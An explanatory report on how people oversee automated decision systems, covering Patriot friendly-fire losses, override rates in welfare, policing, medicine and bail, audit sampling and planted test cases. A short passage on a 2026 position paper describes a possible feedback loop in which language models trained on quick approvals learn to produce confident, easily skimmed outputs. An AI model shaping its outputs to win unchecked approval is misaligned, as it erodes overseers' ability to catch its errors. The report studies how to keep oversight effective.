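The battery's crew had little basis for doubt. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the inquiry suspected the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power, although it appeared to the aircraft's crew to be working. The battery was also operating alone, without the communications equipment that would have given its crew a fuller picture of the airspace. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a friendly aircraft. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that the battery had followed its self-defence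 rules and that no single cause was to blame.

More scepticism might still have helped. The inquiry found that the crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, although waiting might have killed them if the symbol had been right.

A second battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in April, bringing the number of dead airmen to three. A Patriot system also mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the fighter bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the war, so the two aircraft they shot down made up 2 of 11 engagements, which matches the 18% friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

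The Army identified skill loss as part of the problem. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills officers needed to follow other aircraft "have atrophied". This fits Bainbridge's claim that people lose skills they don't use, but it does not show that automation caused the loss, since the Army had chosen what to train the officers for.

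The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that crews should have a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board also blamed poor identification systems and the lack of a way to combine data from different sensors. For the Tornado, those faults probably mattered more than whether the crew or the system decided to fire. A crew with more authority could easily have made the same decision if it had seen the same false symbol, received no response from the aircraft and had a minute to decide.

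After the war the Army was reportedly speeding up work on a system for tracking friendly forces, but the training problem was harder to fix. In 2010 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, found that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply a stronger version of Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and build up knowledge. Their judgement weakens, so they supervise less well. Beginners may never develop that judgement.

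Language models could add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's industrial controllers did not have, because developers often train them on people's reactions. If developers count a tired user's quick approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next approval quicker still. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop. It would occur only if developers treated approvals as a measure of quality without checking them against anything else, so it is easier to avoid than the loss of practice.

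The paper has no new data, and much of its evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay. Whether that evidence applies to oversight depends on the job. A programmer who supervises a coding agent has stopped writing much of the code, so he loses practice in the skill he needs to review it. A claims reviewer who spends eight minutes investigating each flagged claim is still doing the work. Losing the other claims threatens her skill, but reviewing the flagged ones may help preserve it.

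Critics might say that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a person using a search engine evaluates results, whereas a person using an agent has to authorise actions while the agent's plan is still unfolding. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason not to rely on adaptation, but it doesn't show that people's judgement will keep getting worse.

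Their remedies allow exception-only review. Because they consider expert attention scarce, they would reserve it for decisions that need human judgement and check the rest automatically. They would also present a finished unit of work as one batch, so that a reviewer could judge related actions together. Their dispute with developers is therefore mainly about whether the reviewer remains able to judge decisions, and less about how many the reviewer sees.

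### Fewer cases and more time

People who review only the exceptions can do better than people who review everything, because they have more time for each case. In the claims office, ten reviewers shared 500 flagged claims instead of 10,000. The radiologists in the Spanish screening trial also did well with fewer scans to read, though AI support may explain that.

Reviewers keep the extra time only as long as the employer pays for it. If the insurer allows four minutes per flagged claim, five reviewers can handle the 500, and it may let the other five go. The remaining five then have only as much time per claim as a proper check requires. When the software breaks down, they have to review 10,000 claims, which is too many for five people, however skilled they are.

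Some skills can also be allowed to fade. Macnamara and colleagues accept that human skill at a task may become unnecessary if AI becomes nearly perfect at it, although they expect medicine to keep producing new diseases and unusual patients. Letting a skill fade can make financial sense even when the AI is imperfect. Suppose the bank's software is unavailable for 100 of its 10,000 monthly applications, and officers decide those unaided. If years of seeing only exceptions have doubled their error rate from 5% to 10%, the bank makes five more mistakes a month. At €200 each, those mistakes cost €1,000 a month, so the bank would lose money by spending more than that to keep its officers ready for breakdowns.

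A decline in everyday judgement would be more expensive. The officers need the same skill to find the 180 errors in each month's flagged applications. If their detection rate fell from 75% to 60%, another 27 errors a month would get through, at a cost of €5,400. A bank that considers only breakdowns would therefore overlook most of the cost of skill loss. Breakdowns matter more in aviation and air defence, where a single failed takeover can outweigh years of smooth operation.

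### Learning the job when software does the easy part

The officers in these examples learned their trade before the software arrived. Bainbridge noticed the same thing in 1983 in automated plants, where the supervisors were former manual operators "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The pilots in Casner's study and the Polish doctors had also learned to work unaided, so their results can't show how someone who never learned to would perform.

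A bank's new loan officer used to begin with hundreds of ordinary applications, which were dull but taught her what a normal payslip looks like. Under exception-only review, her first file is one the software had trouble with, from a pile in which more than a third of the decisions are wrong. She has to recognise what is odd about it without having seen ordinary ones. She may also come to expect errors everywhere, which would make her a poor judge of the full range of applications if she ever had to take over.

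Macnamara and colleagues warn that a trainee's results can hide such gaps. They expect people who learn a task with a good AI assistant to improve quickly and do better than those who learn without one, but only while they have the assistant. A manager who looks only at assisted work could promote the trainee who depends most on the assistant.

Vaishya and Vaish imagine a surgical resident planning treatment for a complex fracture near a joint. Traditionally, she would read the scans, make a diagnosis, propose a plan and defend it to a senior surgeon. If software immediately classifies the fracture and recommends how to fix it, she may become very good at checking answers without learning to produce them. An experienced surgeon can test the recommendation against what he already knows, but a resident may start from it.

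They still see a use for AI in training, because it can give feedback and point out findings that a beginner has overlooked. Macnamara and colleagues likewise see little danger in teaching software designed to make students independent. Vaishya and Vaish want residents to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, then explain any difference, and to do some practice entirely without AI. This takes longer than checking a finished answer, and the hospital pays for the time now, while the benefit comes years later and perhaps to another employer.

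Flagged cases could be good teaching material, since many of them contain a real error. But Bainbridge points out that the knowledge reviewers need develops only through use and feedback, and many reviewers get little feedback. A new loan officer who wrongly upholds a refusal will rarely find out, because the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

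## Override rates and what they show

A bank rarely learns whether a loan officer was right to uphold its software's refusal of a loan, but the software records every decision she changes. The bank can use these records to work out her **override rate**, the share of reviewed decisions that she replaces with her own. A high rate might mean that she is vigilant or that the software is bad, and a low one that the software is good or that she isn't reading the files.

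### Two reviewers who each override 60 claims

Two reviewers with the same override rate can be very different. At the claims office, 120 of every 500 flagged claims are wrong. Suppose reviewers A and B each review 500 such claims and override 60.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 12% | 12% |
| Overrides of wrong decisions, out of 120 | 54 (45%) | 14 (12%) |
| Overrides of right decisions, out of 380 | 6 (1.6%) | 46 (12%) |
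| Wrong decisions left after the review | 72 | 152 |

B did no better than someone picking 60 claims at random, who would find about 14 errors because the software decided 24% of the claims wrongly. If overriding a correct decision always makes it wrong, B's overrides also increased the total number of errors.

To tell A from B, the office needs two rates. One is the detection rate, *D*. The other is the **false override rate**, *F*, the share of right decisions that the reviewer overrides. If *w* is the share of the decisions she sees that are wrong,

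override rate = w × D + (1 − w) × F

For A this is 0.24 × 0.45 + 0.76 × 0.016, and for B it is 0.24 × 0.12 + 0.76 × 0.12. Both come to 12%.

The override rate sets an upper limit on the detection rate. Someone who overrides 12% of decisions when 24% are wrong can't have caught more than half of the errors. A very low override rate can therefore show that a reviewer is missing errors, if somebody knows roughly how often the system is wrong.

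### Rare overrides in Poland and Spain

In 2014 Poland introduced a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 data points, including age, gender, disability and answers to a computer-based interview. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. The system put about 30% of people in the third profile, for which job centres offered little in practice. Clerks could override the computer's choice, but early statistics indicate they did so in just under one case in 100.

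If the system put 5% of people in the wrong profile, clerks corrected at most a fifth of those mistakes. If it misplaced only 1%, they could have corrected nearly all the mistakes, but job centres didn't rate the system that highly. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned an override.

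The count may also miss some disagreement. In some cases staff adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected. During the interview, the clerk had to match the person's account of their main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 set answers. A clerk who knew which answers led to the second profile could have picked those, and the records would then show that she accepted the computed profile.

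*How context matters* (2025), a study of the same Polish system, argues that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on machines. It finds that policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology also affect how frontline staff oversee an algorithm.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to victims of gender violence. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers may change the automatic outcome but keep it in 95% of cases, and that the victim's protection depends on the result. Eticas concludes that this leaves the decision to an algorithm. Its audit relied on reverse engineering, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that Eticas had no access to the relevant data.

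The 95% figure fits that conclusion, but attentive officers would produce the same figure if the system were wrong one time in 20. In one case described in a press report in the AI Incident Database, an officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions about Lobna Hemid, whose husband regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. To find out how often officers accept scores that are too low, someone would have to sample accepted scores and check what happened to the victims.

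### Prescribing alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospital doctors override their software far more often. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. Here the software checks the doctor's decision, so an override means the doctor goes ahead with the order despite the warning.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them, depending on the study. Experts who checked the patients' records judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. One of the 23 studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows how little the override rate reveals about whether doctors were right:

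| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides that experts judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that switched off every alert with an override rate above 75% would therefore lose some badly needed kidney warnings along with some useless allergy warnings.

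Experts usually judge whether an override was appropriate from the patient's chart. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which concerns drugs that can damage the kidneys, a researcher extracted the records for 300 overrides and an attending physician reviewed each one. Neither knew how often individual doctors overrode alerts. Reviewers in such studies agree closely, but their agreement shows only that they applied the same criteria. A doctor's stated reason of "will monitor" could count as appropriate if it fitted the guidelines. Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

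Another weakness of the share of appropriate overrides is that it depends heavily on how good the alerts are. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts, including 182 that doctors had not overridden, and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so these alerts were probably worse than average. A doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right 93% of the time but missed all 28 relevant alerts. An appropriateness figure of 92% is therefore impressive only if many of the alerts deserved attention.

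In more recent studies, clinicians overrode nearly all alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening. In two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Allergy alerts were among those they most often overrode wrongly, whereas most studies in the 2020 review found allergy overrides largely appropriate. A hospital therefore can't safely rely on another's findings to decide which alerts to drop.

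Clinicians can be much more selective when alerts are rarer. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall, but the rate was 60% when the patient had taken this kind of painkiller before and 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. They overrode 30% of alerts for patients with the more serious genetic problem and 39% for patients with the milder one.

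These clinicians were evidently responding to something about the patient, although the counts can't show whether earlier use was a good enough reason to go ahead. Override rates ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. Rheumatologists may see more patients who have taken these painkillers for years, so a manager's ranking of departments by override rate might mostly reflect differences between their patients.

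### Bail judges and the defendants they detained

An expert can read a patient's chart and decide whether a warning about the kidneys was justified, but for some decisions nobody can find out the right answer afterwards. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains him, the court never learns whether he would have returned for trial. Similarly, if a bank officer refuses a loan that an algorithm recommended, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

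*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

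The method relies on the court's rota, which gave defendants arrested at the same time and place a judge more or less at random. It has three steps:

1. Take all the defendants below a certain risk score. Some judges released nearly all of them, so the misconduct among those defendants is close to what would happen if the court released the whole group.
2. Compare judges who released different shares of the group, and extend the trend to a judge who releases everyone. This gives an estimate of how often the group would commit misconduct if the algorithm alone decided and released them all.
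3. Repeat this for other risk scores, then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases 83% of defendants competes with a rule that releases the 83% with the lowest scores.

Matching the release rates is important because a judge could always reduce misconduct by detaining more people. When the rates match, she does better than the algorithm only if she is better at choosing whom to release.

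Judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, about 15%. Some 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Much like reviewers A and B, the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

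They did differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the less skilled judges gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

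Angelova and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that judges override the algorithm because they care about something besides misconduct: the law in this city allows bail judges to consider nothing else, and the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. A more serious limit on applying their findings elsewhere is that these judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes. A claims reviewer who can call a hospital is more likely to learn information the software lacks.

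The study also shows that an employer would find it hard to grade its reviewers. Without the random assignment, the same records would have been consistent with anywhere from none to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Even with random assignment and about 600 cases per judge on average, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the good ones. Angelova and colleagues conclude that replacing the judges' discretion would substantially reduce misconduct, but that no single oversight policy suits everyone, because the best judges improve on the algorithm.

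### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a different kind of test. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the chance of events such as a child's removal from home. When the risk of removal was highest, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

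For part of this period, the tool misread some of its inputs, for instance by counting zero where a family had a record, so some scores were too high and others too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

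Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the screen called mandatory and overrode 34%, even though overrides needed approval. When the "mandatory" label was a mistake, they overrode 43%. The 34% includes those mistaken labels, so the override rate for correct labels was below 34%. The difference is modest, and workers still followed 57% of the mistaken labels.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The recalculated score is only another prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a worker was right. But social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. As in the bail cases, nobody knows what social workers would have found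 if they had visited the families who weren't investigated.

The workers hadn't ignored the tool, since the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still look up the correct information in the county's records and had learned to make these decisions without a score. They couldn't test either explanation. Also, most of the mistaken scores were close to the correct ones. They conclude that the results show the risks of full automation and the value of letting people contradict a tool.

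The bail study seems to show the opposite, but the two studies tested different abilities. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people notice when a tool is working from bad data, while Angelova and colleagues tested whether people can improve on a tool that is working as intended. A bank's loan officers might well catch a payslip that the software had misread, yet make worse decisions when they overrode its judgement of an applicant. In that case, the bank should encourage overrides that correct bad data and discourage those that only dispute the software's judgement, which it can do only if officers record their reasons.

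### Overrides that depend on who is being judged

Reviewers may also override a system more readily for some groups than for others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call it "selective adherence" when people follow algorithmic advice only in some cases, particularly when it matches a stereotype.

In a 2019 paper summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the economist Albright found that the gap between Black and white defendants' incarceration rates widened after Kentucky introduced a risk tool for bail decisions. This was partly because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black, so Black and white defendants with the same rating could get different decisions.

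De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for similar selective overriding in Allegheny County and did not find it. For the highest-risk cases, investigations increased for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children. Workers also did not seem to treat these cases differently in richer and poorer neighbourhoods. An organisation should therefore check for selective overriding rather than assume it occurs.

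An analysis of overrides needs to check their direction as well as their number. Suppose a loan officer reviews the AI's decisions on 100 applications from each of two groups and overrides ten in each. If she approves ten applications the AI refused in one group and refuses ten it approved in the other, both groups have an override rate of 10%, but the first gets ten more loans and the second ten fewer.

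### Blame, paperwork and other influences

A reviewer may believe that a recommendation is wrong and still follow it, because of what an override would cost her. Let *p* be the probability, in her judgement, that the recommendation is wrong. Let *a* be the blame she expects for following a wrong recommendation, *b* the blame for overriding a right one, and *k* the extra work of an override. If she considers only her own interests, she overrides when

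p × a > (1 − p) × b + k

If a reviewer expects equal blame for wrongly overriding a recommendation and wrongly accepting it, and overriding takes no extra work, she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If she expects nine times as much blame for a mistaken override, she needs to be more than 90% sure the recommendation is wrong, even before counting the extra work. The Polish clerks who feared their supervisors may have been in this position.

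Kentucky judges already saw risk scores. In June 2011 they also started to receive recommendations, but only for scores below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). Albright found that in marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40%. McKay points out in *Who decides?* (2025) that judges changed their decisions although the algorithm's predictions had not changed. Albright thinks the recommendations reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes, because they could say they had followed the official advice.

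Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the added caution did not make the judges' decisions more accurate.

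The extra work of overriding matters most when an employer sets a productivity target. The claims office's ten reviewers have about eight minutes for each flagged claim. If an override requires a written explanation that takes 16 minutes, the reviewer loses the time she needs to complete two more claims towards her target, while agreeing with the software takes no extra time. VioGén's auditors recommended, among other things, that officers add a written justification to the score. If officers had to write one whether or not they agreed, accepting the score would no longer be quicker than overriding it.

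Supervisors can also reverse overrides. *Risk Assessment as Policy* studied a tool that US immigration officers used when deciding whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, and it began recommending detention much more often. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a detention recommendation, and their supervisors overruled more of the releases officers chose. An organisation therefore can't rely on a stable override rate as evidence that its system still works as it used to.

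The override rate can also change when people's behaviour doesn't. In one emergency department, the rate rose from 60.8% to 67.4% after the hospital replaced the rules that trigger prescribing alerts, according to *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system*. The new rules produced a different mix of alerts; for the painkiller ketorolac, the share of orders that set off an alert fell from 62% to 8%. Doctors may have judged each kind of alert as they had before.

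Tiredness is easier to separate from these influences. If an office assigns cases at random throughout the day, morning and afternoon cases will contain about the same share of errors. An override rate that falls during the day would then point to a change in the reviewers rather than the cases. The reviewers might still have stopped making mistaken overrides, so the office would need to check some of the afternoon cases to find out.

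### When reviewers see only the exceptions

Override rates become harder to interpret when an organisation moves to exception-only review, because flagged decisions are wrong more often than the rest. Reviewer A overrides 45% of the wrong decisions she sees and 1.6% of the right ones. If she reviewed all 10,000 of a day's claims at those rates, she would override about 90 of the 200 wrong decisions and 155 of the 9,800 right ones, an override rate of 2.4%. On flagged claims alone, her rate is 12%. A manager comparing the two rates might conclude that the software had got much worse or that Reviewer A had got much more careful, although neither had changed.

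A's usefulness does change, because if she reviewed all 10,000 claims, her mistaken overrides would outnumber the errors she corrected. An organisation therefore can't take a reviewer's results on exceptions as evidence that she should review everything, and poor results under confirm-each review don't show that she would be bad at exceptions.

The override rate also depends on where the office sets its threshold for flags. Suppose it doubles the number of flagged claims to 1,000, and the additional 500 include only 10 errors. At the same two rates, A's override rate falls from 12% to about 7%, even though she now catches slightly more errors. To measure the software by overrides, the office would have to compare only claims with similar confidence scores.

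Unflagged claims don't affect the override rate. If an update made the software underpay another 300 claims a day with high confidence, the rate would stay at 12%.

Using override rates to decide what to flag is risky. Reviewers might almost never override decisions on dental claims because the software is right, because they don't know enough about dentistry to disagree, or because they don't have the 16 minutes an override takes. The office might reasonably stop flagging these claims because of the low rate, but then it would get no more overrides that could reveal a mistake.

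## Checking the cases nobody reviewed

The claims office's override records don't cover the 9,500 claims a day that its software settles without a flag. Someone has to review some of those claims to find out how well the software decides them.

### What a sample of 300 can show

Of the 9,500 unflagged claims, 80 are wrong, or 0.84%. Suppose an auditor draws 300 of them at random each day and reads them carefully. Her sample will contain 2.5 errors on average, but on about 8% of days it will contain none:

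(1 − 0.0084)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08

A sample with no errors limits how many mistakes the software is likely to have made, though it doesn't prove that there were none. If a share *p* of the decisions is wrong, a sample of *n* will contain no errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so after *n* cases without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. This is called the **rule of three**.

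If a day's sample of 300 claims contains no errors, the limit is 1%, or 95 unflagged errors a day, which is more than the office actually has. If the software flags 120 errors and misses 95, its flag recall is 56%, so one day's sample can't rule out a recall that low. A month of audits gives a much better estimate. In 20 working days the auditor reads 6,000 claims and finds about 51 errors, which puts the number of unflagged errors between about 60 and 106 a day and the flag recall between 53% and 67%, assuming the software stayed the same all month.

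Auditing 300 claims at four minutes each takes 20 of the office's 70 hours a day. The reviewers would have six minutes for each flagged claim instead of eight. An office that doesn't want to give up that much time could audit 60 claims a day and reach 300 in a week.

Auditors also make mistakes. One who catches 80% of the errors she sees will find none on about 13% of days, and a clean sample of 300 then supports an upper limit on the error rate no tighter than 1.25%. If she also disputes 1% of the correct decisions, she will report about three false errors and two real ones a day, so a second person needs to check the decisions she disputes. She should also reach her own decision before she sees the software's. Otherwise automation bias could make her miss the same errors that ordinary reviewers miss.

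### Looking harder where errors do more harm

Random samples often miss errors that are rare and serious. Suppose that 190 of the unflagged claims concern cancer treatment and that the software has wrongly refused four of them. A random sample of 300 unflagged claims has a 12% chance of including any of the four. If the auditor instead draws 100 of the cancer claims and 200 of the other 9,310, the chance rises to 95%.

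She then has to correct for the way she chose the sample. Suppose she finds two errors in each group. Four errors in 300 claims looks like a rate of 1.3%, but cancer claims make up a third of her sample and only 2% of the unflagged claims. Each cancer claim she read stands for 1.9 claims, and each of the others stands for about 47:

estimated errors = 2 × 1.9 + 2 × 46.55 ≈ 97, or 1.0% of 9,500

The same problem arises when a company tests an automated checker. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), 950 of 1,000 items are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A proportional sample of 100 contains two defective items, so missing one changes the checker's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. In a test set with 40 items of each kind, missing one changes it by 2.5 points. The tester must then reweight the results to estimate performance in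 ordinary use.

Weighting a sample by risk works only for risks that somebody has thought of. Nobody at the bank knew that its software misread parental leave, so nobody would have drawn extra files with that kind of gap. Part of every audit should stay purely random, even though reviewers find fewer serious errors per hour that way.

### How long a fault can last

If an auditor finds four errors one day and two the next, the difference is probably due to chance. The office needs a threshold for investigating. Suppose the auditor catches every error in the daily sample of 300, and the office investigates whenever there are eight or more.

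| Wrong decisions among the day's 9,500 unflagged claims | Average number in the sample | Chance of 8 or more | Average wait before an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (the usual number) | 2.5 | 0.4% | About a year |
| 160 | 5.1 | 14% | About 7 working days |
| 240 | 7.6 | 49% | About 2 working days |
| 380 | 12.0 | Over 90% | About 1 working day |

When the number of errors is normal, the office investigates needlessly about once a year. It would notice almost at once if an update caused 300 more underpayments a day. But if an update doubled the number of errors, the office would start investigating only after about seven working days, and by then the software would have made more than 500 extra mistakes. Lowering the limit would shorten the wait but cause more needless investigations.

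A fault that affects one claim a day would take about 32 working days to appear in the sample, and it would hardly change the error count. The auditor could still notice it if she records what went wrong as well as how often. If the software misreads even one claim in a way she has never seen before, that may justify an investigation.

### Fake weapons in airport baggage

An audit of unflagged claims measures the software, but the office also needs to know how well its reviewers handle the flagged ones. It can test them with cases that contain known errors. Many airports do this through **threat image projection**, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners get feedback on their answers, and the airport records the share of fake threats each screener detects. Under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum must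 take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

The fake threats also raise the number of targets screeners see, which might make them better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for one letter among similar ones, such as a T among Ls. In one experiment, 81 students looked for either of two letters in 150 displays, with and without 50 planted displays scattered among them. The planted displays raised the share of real targets the students found from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

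The gain depended on which letters the researchers planted. One letter appeared in 80% of the planted displays, and detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose by three points, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain these differences.

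A bank that planted only misread payslips might therefore teach its officers to check payslips but not to find mistakes in a list of debts. To help prevent this, the bank can model new planted files on the wrong decisions its auditors find among the unflagged files, since these are errors the software has actually made.

Planted targets helped the students even when they got no feedback about them. Students who got feedback found more targets overall (75.1%, compared with 68.0%). But the gap was not significantly different in displays without planted targets, where neither group got feedback, so it may partly reflect a difference between the groups. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because a planted target that a person overlooks can't change how common she thinks targets are.

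These displays were simple, and the targets were not very rare. One in five ordinary displays contained a target, and a quarter of all the displays were planted. A bank that planted one file in 100 might see a much smaller benefit. Becker and colleagues cite research at real airports in which threat detection improved where threat image projection was adopted, compared with airports that had not adopted it, and screeners found the job more engaging with it. Much of the performance data in the United States is classified, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well the system works there.

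### When reviewers recognise the plants

If a screener can tell which threats are fake, her score is weak evidence of how she would do with a real one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images from a European airport. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

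Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the fake threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overstate how many real threats screeners would detect, because the unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The scores are better for comparing screeners, since those who find more fake threats also do better in certification tests. The researchers recommend placing more of the fake weapons inside bags, where only 8% of images looked unrealistic, compared with 65% of images of loose items in trays. They would still put some in trays so that screeners don't stop looking there.

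An old date or a familiar name could show a reviewer that a loan file was planted. The bank would also have to make sure that a planted refusal never reached a real applicant.

A small number of planted errors is a weak basis for judging an individual officer. If she catches 15 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%. If she catches 75 of 100, the range is 65% to 83%. A bank can pool its officers' results to see whether the whole department is getting worse, but it would need many months of planted errors to fairly call one officer more careful than another.

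Planted files also can't replace the audit, because they only measure how many errors a reviewer catches in the files she sees. They provide no information about the files the software never sends her.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to make the reviewer decide before she sees the software's recommendation, so that she has to examine the file herself. Researchers call designs like this **cognitive forcing functions** because they interrupt a person who might otherwise accept the first answer on the screen.

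*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified this ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In one design, people made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

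| Share who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all the pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly when the AI was wrong, but that share was still far lower than with no AI. Across all the pictures, the designs brought no significant improvement. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests this is because forcing designs also make people rely less on the AI when it is right. A bank would gain from these designs mainly if accepting a wrong recommendation did more harm than rejecting a right one.

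The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment isn't evidence that deciding first is better than a short wait. Both take extra time. A 30-second wait per claim would add about four hours a day for the claims office's 500 flagged claims, but 83 hours if reviewers had to see all 10,000, which is more than ten people work in a day. Deciding first can take as long as doing the job unaided. Exception-only review makes both designs practical because they apply to fewer cases.

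People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its review screen based on user preference could easily pick the wrong one. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most from the forcing designs, while the others improved at spotting the right ingredient but not significantly at choosing the best replacement.

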